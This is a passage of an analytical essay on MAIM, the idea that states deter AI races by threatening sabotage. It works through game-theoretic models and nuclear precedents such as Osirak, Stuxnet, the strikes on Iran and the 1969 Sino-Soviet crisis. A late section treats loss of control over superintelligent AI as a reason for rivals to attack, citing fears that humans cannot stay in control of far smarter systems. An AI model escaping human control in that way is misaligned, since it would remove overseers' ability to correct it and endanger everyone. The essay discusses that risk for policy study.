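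In a simple version, war destroys a share *d* of everything in dispute, and the states care almost as much about the future as about the present. If the rising state's chance of victory jumps by Δ, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*. A war that destroys 20 per cent of what is in dispute is worthwhile for the declining state if the jump exceeds 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, the jump would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

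That is reassuring about an all-out war between nuclear powers, but less so about sabotage. If an attack would destroy only 5 per cent of the benefits, a shift in power of just over 5 percentage points would be enough to justify it. This probably overstates the temptation to attack, because war in Powell's model settles the dispute for good, while sabotage may only delay a project. Still, sabotage would destroy less than nuclear war, which makes MAIM's threat more credible but could also make attacks rational over fairly small shifts in power.

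Powell describes another reason for fighting that the model leaves out. A state may choose war if maintaining the forces to deter its opponent indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. MAIM could require years of espionage and constant readiness to sabotage projects. A government unwilling to keep paying for this might prefer one large attack on its rival's AI industry.

Fearon also finds that a rising state can sometimes avert an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European powers that gained territory were often expected to let others make compensating gains. An AI leader could similarly hand over chips or models, as long as this reduced its future advantage. A promise to share later would have the same problem as Russia's promise in the Balkans.

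### Secret projects and false alarms

A government chooses whether to race for AI, unlike Fearon's rising state, which grows stronger without choosing to. Debs and Monteiro (2014) study this kind of choice in *Known Unknowns*, arguing that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than unplanned economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they can't, a state may try to finish a weapon before they find out, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence of the investment.

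This is the closest match in the theory to MAIM. The first version of the model made the strong assumption that the rival notices every project, but the rival may notice only some of them in time to attack. If sabotage succeeds 80 per cent of the time, catching three projects in four would reduce the ceiling from 150 to 62.5. If the rival caught fewer than two in three, the range would disappear, because trying to hide a project would be worth the risk.

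False alarms create the opposite problem. The rival may be unsure whether a project is a bid for dominance, and an attack prevents harm only if it is. At a prize of 100, the rival would need to be more than 50 per cent sure before attacking, but at a prize of 500 the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

A state that expects an attack on weak evidence has less reason to hold back, because holding back may not spare it the damage *x*. If it believes its rival would attack whether or not it raced, the ceiling falls to 50, the same as the floor, and the threat no longer deters it.

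More information doesn't always lead to peace. Powell points out that as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims during the 1930s, it became more confident that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Inspectors in an AI laboratory could similarly confirm a government's worst suspicions. Debs and Monteiro's result is reassuring because a state that knows others can see its investment chooses not to invest. If the investment is already well advanced, a rival may use the same transparency to decide when to strike.

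*Hedging for Better Bets*, a later model in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, offers a more hopeful way to deal with uncertainty. It finds that limited containment short of war can make a rising state's cooperation more informative, because a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. This can be enough to keep the declining state from attacking, even during a large shift in power. Chip export restrictions might work as this kind of containment.

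But the model assumes that the two states' goals may be compatible. If one country seemed determined to gain a strategic monopoly, its rival would already have concluded that they aren't. The argument is more useful while governments are still trying to work out whether a rival wants dominance or just a productive AI industry.

### Unlimited prizes and nuclear weapons

Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon applied similar reasoning to AI in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit, which he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if one accepts this premise, the only rational course is to destroy work on such AI everywhere, by force if necessary.

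Unlimited stakes justify almost any attack in the model too, but they also justify racing, as with the infinite jackpot. Fearon, however, doesn't think it would make much sense to race for godlike powers, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. In the model's terms, *H* can be enormous for everyone else without *G* being equally enormous for the country that wins.

If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a state from an AI leader, both *G* and *H* are much smaller than advocates of racing suppose. The prize might then fall below the floor, in which case governments would race without attacking each other. That peace wouldn't be a success for MAIM, because the threat of sabotage wouldn't have caused it.

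Nuclear weapons also raise *k*, the cost of attacking. With sabotage at 80 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, the range disappears once that cost reaches 60. A state with exposed datacentres can therefore still be safe from sabotage if it can threaten a painful enough response.

Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can sometimes prevail even with weaker conventional forces. On this account, each government can raise *k* and *x* during the crisis by escalating. A rival that feared subjugation might outbid a racer that wanted a commercial advantage. If both thought their survival was at stake, neither would have much reason to stop bidding.

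Whether the threat works depends on what leaders believe about all of these quantities, as Karl Mueller also stresses. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is impractical, a government that hasn't accepted his argument could still attack to prevent one.

### What the model leaves out

The model allows one project and one attack. A rival that could attack again after a failure would pose a much greater threat. If the second attack were as likely to work as the first, the project's chance of surviving sabotage would fall from 20 to 4 per cent. At a prize of 300, the racer would then expect to lose 11 instead of gaining 15, so it would hold back.

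But the racer could try again, and its second project might be harder to attack. Suppose it responds to successful sabotage by dispersing its datacentres, which reduces the next attack's chance of success from 80 to 50 per cent. At a prize of 100, the first attempt loses 5 on average, but there is an 80 per cent chance that it is sabotaged and the racer makes a second attempt, which gains 10 on average. Overall, the racer can expect to gain 3 (−5 + 0.8 × 10), so the threat no longer deters it. The tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, in which both sides kept sabotaging and kept making progress, resemble these repeated attempts more than the single attack in the model.

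Governments may also disagree about how well sabotage would work. Suppose the rival correctly puts its chance of success at 80 per cent, but the racer puts it at 50 per cent. At a prize of 100, the racer will go ahead and the rival will attack. If both had put the chance at 80 per cent, the racer would have held back at this prize, though agreeing on either figure might not have prevented a race or an attack at other prizes.

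The rival can't easily correct the mistake. Fearon gives the example of Japan in 1904, whose military leaders thought they had an even chance of beating Russia if they attacked immediately. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan couldn't convince Russia just by saying its forces were better than they looked, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. This problem is especially awkward for hackers, because they can't demonstrate a flaw in a target's systems without revealing what to repair.

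With more than two states, the threat could become stronger or weaker. Several rivals could attack the same project, but each would prefer another to take the risk. At a prize of 100, a single attack is clearly worthwhile. Once one state has committed to attacking, however, a second state would avoid only 8 of further harm by attacking too, and would lose 20 by doing so. Each might wait for the other until it was too late. The racer would also have to consider whether a third country might win while it held back, which would have the same effect as a larger *q*.

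Each country in the model also acts as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that leaders may choose a war that leaves their country worse off if winning would help them stay in power. A president whose political future depended on winning the AI race might similarly take a gamble that the country should refuse.

The model's most important simplification may be that losses stay the same as the prize grows. A government that expected to win world dominance would probably invest more than one that expected a slightly better economy, so it would also have more to lose. Suppose the racer's total losses under attack were always 15 per cent of the prize and the rival's losses from attacking were always 20 per cent. The size of the prize would then not affect either condition. The threat would deter bids for prizes of every size if sabotage worked more than 70 per cent of the time, and would deter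 no bids if it worked less often.

In that version, whether the threat works depends only on how vulnerable the project is, which is close to what supporters of MAIM believe. But some of the additional investment would pay for protection. If tripling the prize led a government to harden its project until sabotage worked only 60 per cent of the time, the threat would fail even though the government had more money at risk.

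## What attacks on nuclear programmes show about stakes and vulnerability

No government has openly attacked a rival to stop its AI research. The closest precedents are nuclear, because governments have often had to decide whether to attack a rival's programme before it produced a bomb. The political scientist Jack Levy describes crossing the nuclear threshold as the clearest case of how even a limited shift in power can provoke preventive action.

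### Fear and opportunity

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested statistically what leads states to attack nuclear programmes. They gathered the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Serious consideration included approving a strike that never took place, asking another country to help with one, and arguing for one in private at cabinet level. These cases matter because a list of attacks alone couldn't show why some governments considered force and decided against it.

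They found that fear of the target predicts action. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if they had already fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. The estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Another team later reran the original data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but doesn't independently test the theory.

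By contrast, the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. The 2009 version of the study concludes that states will accept substantial negative consequences if they think a rival's bomb would seriously threaten their security. Fuhrmann adds in a note to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that many of the measures of an attack's likely success and consequences were statistically insignificant.

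This supports the view that stakes matter more than vulnerability, but not conclusively. Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, so a real effect of vulnerability could easily fail to show up in the statistics. The difficulty of an attack may also matter at an earlier stage, by ruling out states that could never carry one out. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but would have struggled to destroy the relevant facilities without help.

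A Syrian reactor offers a cleaner comparison, because two governments considered bombing it in 2007. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to attack it. Bush later wrote that "The Air Force could destroy the target, no sweat", but he expected severe blowback from bombing a sovereign country without warning, and he declined. Israel then bombed the reactor itself. Vulnerability can't explain why only Israel attacked, since the reactor was at least as vulnerable to the American air force as to the Israeli one. Israel had fought Syria repeatedly and had much more to fear from a Syrian bomb than the United States did.

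In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, the only peacetime strikes that Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found were Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and on Syria. The others took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. This record counts against expecting peacetime sabotage to become routine. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, but that was more than seventy years ago.

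A competing study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, puts less weight on enmity. In its model, a state without a non-proliferation deal watches its rival's programme and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. The study finds that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of what happened. The two accounts are partly compatible, because fear could determine which programmes a government watches, and progress when it acts.

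But a government that waits may attack too late to cause much delay. In related work on 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the ones that delayed a programme came well before it was close to a bomb. Governments may therefore be most willing to attack when an attack is least useful. MAIM's proposed trigger, an intelligence recursion, may also come too late.

### Kennedy, Johnson and China's bomb

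American policy towards China in the early 1960s shows how much can depend on a leader's beliefs. President Kennedy and his senior advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities and sending covert paramilitary teams against them, according to documents described by the National Security Archive (2001). His aides and the CIA discussed military action with senior Taiwanese officials. Fuhrmann reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The government also began a huge intelligence effort, according to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

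Historians disagree about how close Kennedy came to using force. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would take or accept action against the Chinese programme. Burr and Richelson think this included military action if necessary. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, thinks Kennedy had no specific plan in mind.

President Johnson inherited the same problem and reacted differently. Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, attributes this to the two men's beliefs about nuclear proliferation. According to a review of her work published by the Carnegie Endowment, Kennedy's pessimism led him to consider a range of military options, while Johnson's optimism seems to have led him to rule them out shortly before China's first test in October 1964. Her later book compares five presidents and several Israeli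 prime ministers and, according to Georgia Tech's summary, argues that leaders' personal beliefs drive their policies on stopping proliferation.

Officials were also giving reasons to be less afraid of a Chinese bomb. A State Department study from October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, said a bomb would have "direct military value" to China because it would deter attacks on Chinese territory. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) describes a study which argued that a Chinese bomb need not restrict America's response to aggression in Asia. According to that study, China was likely to cause much the same trouble as before, through border wars and support for revolutionaries, and American policy did not need to change. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study favourably.

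The comparison is imperfect. China's programme had advanced by the time Johnson had to decide, and he was dealing with Vietnam and an election. Kennedy was killed eleven months before the test, so nobody knows what he would have done. A review in ISSF, a forum for security scholars, finds Whitlark's account compelling but notes a few historical anomalies in the Johnson case.

Neither president attacked, however. Kennedy's fear led him to consider force but was not enough to make him use it, and Fuhrmann says officials in Washington held back partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. An attack might also have hit the wrong targets. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but debris from the test showed that it had used enriched uranium. A raid on suspected plutonium facilities could have started a war and left China's quickest route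 to a bomb intact.

### Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the best-known example of successful prevention. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Israeli leaders didn't trust these arrangements. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs and Israel would have been lost.

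The danger of attack had not made Iraq abandon the reactor. Iranian aircraft had already bombed it in 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, causing minor damage, and Iraq continued the project. The Israeli raid then destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq also lost a supplier, because France refused to help its nuclear programme after the raid.

Iraq's determination seems to have increased. An analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that the attack triggered a "far more focused and determined" effort to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq was on the threshold of success when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted this effort. The new programme was also harder to attack. American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991 but missed some because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were.

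It is hard to say how much of this the raid caused, because Saddam had other reasons to want a bomb, including a long war with Iran. Still, the raid may have delayed one project while making Iraq want the next one more and hide it better.

Syria, by contrast, bulldozed the site of its destroyed reactor, and nobody has publicly identified a replacement. It had depended on North Korean help, which may have made it harder to start again. The United States and China would be much better placed to rebuild an AI project than either Arab state was to rebuild its reactor, since they have the engineers, the money and most of the suppliers they would need.

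### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a closer parallel to the covert sabotage envisaged in MAIM. This computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010. The plant enriched uranium by spinning it at very high speed in centrifuges. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings, so the engineers could easily have blamed faulty equipment.

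The Stuxnet sabotage couldn't deter Iran while Iran didn't know about it. Its immediate benefit was a delay, probably a modest one. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and their estimates of the time lost range from very little to about two years. Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching. In 2015 it accepted limits on its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Stuxnet may have bought some time for those negotiations, but it didn't make Iran give up enrichment.

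Stuxnet shows that attackers can damage a closely guarded facility that isn't connected to the internet, but it depended on detailed knowledge of industrial equipment that changed slowly. AI developers constantly revise their software, so an attacker might need much more up-to-date knowledge of its target. The damage would also be harder to measure. Outsiders could estimate the damage at Natanz because IAEA inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges there, whereas no equivalent inspectorate counts failed training runs.

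### Iran since June 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli or American attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage suggested. Israel and Iran had no history of direct war. Iran had also spread its programme over many sites, some of them possibly secret, and had enough expertise to rebuild what it lost fairly quickly.

That forecast held for thirteen years. Israel then attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June, according to the text of an IAEA report printed in November 2026 by Tabnak, an Iranian news site. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct attacks in 2024, so they already had the violent history that Fuhrmann and Kreps thought was missing. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences. The 2025 attacks therefore count against their forecast more than their theory, but we can't tell from this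 case whether fear or opportunity led to the attacks, because both had grown.

Years of threats did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, but they may have limited how far it went. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 while continuing to enrich uranium. If Iran was trying to stay just below the level that would provoke an attack, the threats produced some of the restraint that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for in AI. But stopping short of a bomb did not protect Iran from attack in the end, and other governments may conclude that partial restraint isn't worth much.

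The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The delay at the known plants had therefore lasted at least sixteen months.

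The fate of the uranium is much less clear. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) puts the stockpile at about 972 pounds (441 kilograms), enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The IAEA has not been able to account for it since the attacks. Iran also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

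The missing uranium resembles a trained AI model that survives the loss of its datacentre, but a model is even harder to eliminate because, unlike a canister of uranium, it can be copied.

The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. A year later, Iran was telling the agency that inspections couldn't resume until the American military threat ended. MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will help persuade states to accept inspectors, but Iran has cited the threat of attack as its reason for refusing them.

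Iran has clearly become less willing to cooperate, but none of this proves that it has decided to build a bomb. Tabnak points out that the IAEA reported being unable to verify what happened to the material, which isn't the same as finding evidence that Iran diverted it to a weapon.

The attacks of June 2025 did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme either. The United States and Israel struck Iranian nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. That war was about much more than enrichment, and its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. During the war, Iran damaged Amazon's datacentres in the Gulf. Fighting was still breaking out in November, when American aircraft hit a missile site on an Iranian island and Bahrain reported intercepting Iranian attacks.

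Iran does not appear to have rebuilt, and the threat of further strikes may now be deterring it. After two rounds of attacks, it has good reason to find that threat credible. But Iran may instead be short of money, waiting for the war to end or working in secret elsewhere, and an agency with no inspectors at the damaged sites might not be able to tell which explanation is right.

### The American monopoly of 1945–49

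The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. At the time, this looked as decisive as any technological lead a country had ever held, but neither government started a preventive war over it.

One reason is that American analysts expected the lead to last longer. They thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb around 1953, partly because they didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American project. The lead was also less useful than it appeared, because the United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948 and a war might have allowed the Soviet army to overrun much of western Europe. Many Americans would also have found an unprovoked attack on a recent ally unacceptable.

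The American nuclear monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Avey's *Tempting fate* (2019) is about why states without nuclear weapons confront opponents that have them. In the Berlin case, Soviet leaders could reasonably have guessed that the Americans wouldn't use nuclear weapons over access to a city.

Fuhrmann notes that some members of the American elite called for strikes on the Soviet Union during the 1950s, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out a preventive war in June 1950. RAND's finding that states would be more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one may still be right, but the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union.

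The Soviet government had a strong motive to stop the American nuclear programme but few practical means of attacking its factories and laboratories. Instead, it stole secrets and raced to build its own bomb. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument from vulnerability when the stakes are high and the target is well protected. It also supports the critics who expect theft to shorten any AI lead.

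The parallel fails if a lead in AI could become useful much faster than a lead in nuclear weapons did. In the 1940s the United States could produce nuclear material and assemble bombs only slowly, which gave the Soviet Union time to catch up before the American arsenal became overwhelming. A leader in AI would face similar delays in building new weapons, but not in launching cyberattacks.

### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

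The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is a better precedent for MAIM because both countries had nuclear weapons. In March their troops fought over a disputed border island. Fuhrmann records that the Soviet Union seriously contemplated striking Chinese nuclear facilities, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier, but its arsenal was tiny and it had no missile that could reach Moscow.

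The Soviet Union didn't attack, and historians still debate whether it seriously intended to. It had reason to fear American disapproval, a long war against a huge Chinese army, and even one Chinese weapon reaching a city in the Soviet Far East. It may also have been bluffing to force China into border talks, which began in October.

If so, the threat worked, but the concession was fairly small. China agreed to negotiate but kept its nuclear weapons and continued to build more. MAIM would require a government to give up its chance at the most powerful technology in the world, which is much closer to what China refused to do.

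The balance of power in 1969 also differed from the one MAIM envisages. The Soviet Union had an enormous nuclear advantage over China and still held back. If China threatened an American AI project, it would be threatening a state with a larger nuclear arsenal than its own. The threat could still be credible, but 1969 gives little reason to expect a state in that position to be bolder than the Soviet Union was.

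### From nuclear programmes to AI

Nearly every country that suffered an attack on its nuclear programme lacked nuclear weapons. This limits what one can conclude from Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers. Iraq and Syria could threaten Israel with missiles or terrorism, but an American or Chinese government could threaten to destroy its attacker completely. One exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility, although Israel was widely believed to have the bomb. The missiles came nowhere near it, and Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition, so the episode shows only that a nuclear arsenal doesn't prevent every attack.

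The record may also make deterrence look less effective than it is. If a government never starts a nuclear programme because it expects rivals to bomb the facilities, historians have no programme to study. Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests this should happen when rivals can see an investment clearly. The well-documented cases therefore include a larger share of deterrence's failures than of its successes, and nobody knows how many successes are missing.

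The nuclear cases also support the distinction between interrupting one training run and stopping a country's AI work. Israel set back the Iraqi and Syrian programmes by destroying a single building in each country. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, and the attackers did enormous damage there but still couldn't say where the most important material was.

Covert sabotage may carry over to AI better than bombing because the victim can more easily ignore or deny it. Press reports in 2017 said the United States had tried to disrupt North Korea's missile tests by cyber and electronic means. North Korea already had nuclear weapons by then, so if the reports were right, a state can sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme without starting a war. But North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile that July, so the campaign at most slowed a government that thought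 its survival depended on finishing the programme.

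## How the threat fares if the prize is smaller or contested

With the simple model's base numbers, sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, and the threat of it deters bids for prizes worth between 50 and 150. A prize smaller than governments had feared could fall within that range, where deterrence works, or below it, where nobody tries to stop the race.

### A lead that lasts a few years

Suppose an AI lead benefits the racer by 50 a year and harms the rival by 50 a year until the rival catches up.

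| Length of lead | Prize | Harm an attack would prevent, at a cost of 20 | Racer's average result under attack | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 4 months | 17 | 7 | −13 | Racer goes ahead and rival tolerates it |
| 2 years | 100 | 40 | −5 | Racer holds back |
| 6 years | 300 | 120 | +15 | Racer goes ahead and rival attacks |

At these values, the threat works against leads of one to three years. Published measurements show a gap of only months today, so a rival could reasonably leave the leader alone. But a lead could be worth far more during an intelligence recursion. If it were worth 500 a year, four months would be worth about 167, which is enough for the racer to risk being attacked and for the rival to attack.

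The table assumes that successful sabotage ends the project, but it may only delay the project while the rival keeps working. Then an attack with an 80 per cent chance of success prevents 20 of harm for each year of delay. The attack also costs 20, so a delay of less than a year, such as the six months in Delaney's estimates, isn't worth causing. With a two-year delay, the threat would work against leads of between one and about 2.2 years. A racer that expected a longer lead would go ahead, because enough of the lead would remain after the delay.

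A short lead can also be dangerous. A state that expects its rival to catch up within two years has a reason to use its advantage before then, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's project. Successful sabotage could make a lead that had looked contestable last.

### Benefits that rivals share

A prize can be very valuable to the winner without doing much harm to anyone else. Suppose winning is worth 300 to the racer. The rival would lose 100 in security and influence but gain 60 from better medicines and cheaper software, for a net loss of 40. An attack would prevent only 16 of that harm, less than the 20 the rival would lose by attacking. The threat isn't credible, so the racer goes ahead undisturbed.

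The racer could also deliberately reduce both its prize and the harm to its rival by guaranteeing the rival part of the benefits. If the prize is 300 and would do the rival 300 of harm, a guarantee of 160 lowers both figures to 140. MAIM would then work, because the racer is better off holding back. A guarantee of 260 lowers both to 40, which would make MAIM unnecessary because the rival has no reason to attack. In either case, the rival has to believe that the racer will still share the benefits after winning, which is the commitment problem that Fearon describes.

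Sharing can also encourage restraint when sabotage isn't an option. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner receives the larger payoff, but the other country still benefits from adopting the technology. If either accelerates, both face added risk. Each country is tempted to accelerate when its extra chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the two payoffs, is greater than the harm it expects from that risk.

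Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. First place is worth 100, second place 20, and the shared cost is 10. The temptation to accelerate is 16 (0.2 × 80), which exceeds the shared cost, so both countries accelerate. If second place were worth 60, the temptation would fall to 8 and mutual restraint would become stable. Restraint still wouldn't be guaranteed, because a country that expects the other to accelerate will bear the shared cost anyway and so has reason to accelerate too.

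Abraham and colleagues also mention that the second country could do better than the first by learning from its work without paying for it, in which case neither would have a reason to hurry. Many technology companies have prospered by learning from a rival in this way, but a government is unlikely to count on coming second if it thinks the winner could disarm it.

### Gains that arrive gradually

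Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to produce proportionate gains, and that even real advances will often take years to become useful. On this view, a rival would never face a single moment when it had to attack or submit.

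In the model, a prize that arrives in steps could protect a racer from sabotage. Suppose a prize of 300 arrives in ten steps worth 30 each. Attacking any one step would cost the rival 20 and prevent only 12 of harm, so the rival would let each step pass and eventually lose as much as if the whole prize had arrived at once. Attacking all ten steps would cost 200 and prevent 120 of harm.

A rival that looked ahead might attack even when the first step was harmless in itself, if an early attack could stop the whole series. It would lose 20 to prevent 120 of harm. Gradual progress therefore makes an attack less attractive only when sabotage interrupts one step at a time. Sabotage seems likely to be that limited against a country with many laboratories, but less likely if every later advance depended on one project.

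Gradual progress also gives the rival time to copy the leader's work or build defences, so later steps may do less harm than the early ones suggested. Mazarr accepts that his conclusion would change if there were a single, profound threshold. An intelligence recursion is the most obvious candidate, so his disagreement with MAIM's supporters is largely about whether automated research would speed up suddenly.

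Countries earn money from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. A second version of the model by Abraham and colleagues includes these interim returns, which depend on how fast each country is going. It spreads the race over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. In the earlier example, the temptation to accelerate was 16 and the shared cost was 10. With those values and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns a country at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn at least 6 more per round.

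The result is encouraging only if countries earn more at the slower pace. A country that accelerates might instead sell better products and grow faster. For example, a shared cost of 20 would make restraint stable if the countries chose only once. But if they chose repeatedly, with a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint would fail if accelerating earned an extra 0.5 per round.

Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier when countries can respond to each other. Each promises to develop AI slowly until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. If AGI is distant, a country that cheats could lose the higher returns from mutual restraint for many rounds. This threat is easier to believe than a threat of sabotage, because carrying it out only requires a country to speed up its own AI work.

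### When only one side thinks the prize is vast

Governments may also disagree about how much the prize is worth. The table shows the model's results when each side values it at either 30 or 300 and the racer assumes its rival shares its valuation.

| Racer's expected gain | Harm the rival expects | Outcome |
|---:|---:|---|
| 30 | 30 | Racer goes ahead and rival tolerates it |
| 30 | 300 | Racer goes ahead and rival attacks unexpectedly |
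| 300 | 30 | Racer goes ahead and rival tolerates it |
| 300 | 300 | Racer goes ahead and rival attacks |

The unexpected attack is the worst mistake, because the racer doesn't think it is bidding for dominance. It expects to gain 10 from a useful but unremarkable project, and loses 12 on average when the attack comes. It would have held back if it had known how frightened its rival was. MAIM's advice to announce likely responses beforehand should be most useful in this case, since the racer would give up little by avoiding whatever frightens its rival.

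But the racer has to believe that the fear is sincere, and a government could exaggerate the danger to hold back a competitor. An October 2026 opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, accuses Washington of treating the narrowing technological gap as a threat in itself and warns that the language of arms control could be used to lock in America's advantage. An American warning about a dangerous Chinese project could easily meet the same response.

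American and Chinese leaders seem to talk about the prize differently. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), President Trump repeated his view on 20 November 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, though he now called it "SI", his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". Chan wrote in *China is scared of AI* in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies thought the takeoff point, when AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, was still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seemed to agree, and were concentrating on supply chains and on getting AI used across the economy.

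If both descriptions are accurate, China has little reason to attack an American project yet. A Chinese project might be in more danger, because Washington could see it as a bid for dominance even if Beijing saw it as an ordinary industrial investment. Most discussion of MAIM concerns Chinese sabotage of a leading American project, but this difference in beliefs would make American sabotage of a trailing Chinese one at least as plausible.

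Slogans are weak evidence of what a government would risk a war over. Trump also said that month that he would accept "reasonable" AI regulations unless they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", so he sounded more concerned about an industry than about world domination. Chinese beliefs could change quickly too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger cyberattack skills, and Chan notes that Chinese officials soon grasped the security implications.

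### Loss of control as a separate reason to attack

A rival that fears loss of control may have good reason to stop a project even if winning would bring its owner only a modest advantage. The simple model can include this danger by adding a chance *r* that an undisturbed project leads to loss of control, which would do the rival harm *D*. The threat is then credible if:

*s* · (*p* · *H* + *r* · *D*) > *k*

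Suppose the racer's victory would do the rival only 30 of harm. With no risk of losing control, an attack would prevent 12 of harm, less than the 20 the rival would lose by attacking. A 10 per cent chance of losing control, which would do 200 of harm, raises the harm prevented to 28 and makes an attack worthwhile. If winning is worth only 30 to the racer, it would lose 12 on average under attack, so even a racer that sees no danger of losing control would hold back if it expected an attack.

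A racer that did see the danger would hold back without the threat. With the same 10 per cent chance of suffering 200 of harm itself, it would expect to lose 10 even if nobody attacked. In this example, the rival is willing to attack if it puts the chance of losing control above 5 per cent, and the racer is willing to start the project only if it puts the chance below 5 per cent. The threat therefore matters when the rival's estimate is above that figure and the racer's is below it.

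Such a disagreement is easy to imagine. The people building a system know more about its safeguards than foreign analysts do, but they also have more reason to be optimistic. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, one of MAIM's authors and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 about the danger of losing control of superintelligence. Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Some people who work on advanced AI are evidently also concerned about the danger.

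A shared fear helps less as the prize grows. If winning were worth 300, a racer that accepted the 10 per cent risk could still expect to gain 125 if nobody attacked and 11 if somebody did. A racer might also accept the risk if, as in Tan's model, it expected someone else to build the same dangerous system.

A rival government that claims to fear loss of control while running a similar experiment will look as though it wants to win. Its threat would be more persuasive if it accepted the same limits on its own laboratories as it demands of the racer. That would also give the racer something in return for stopping.

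### Models of pausing and sabotage

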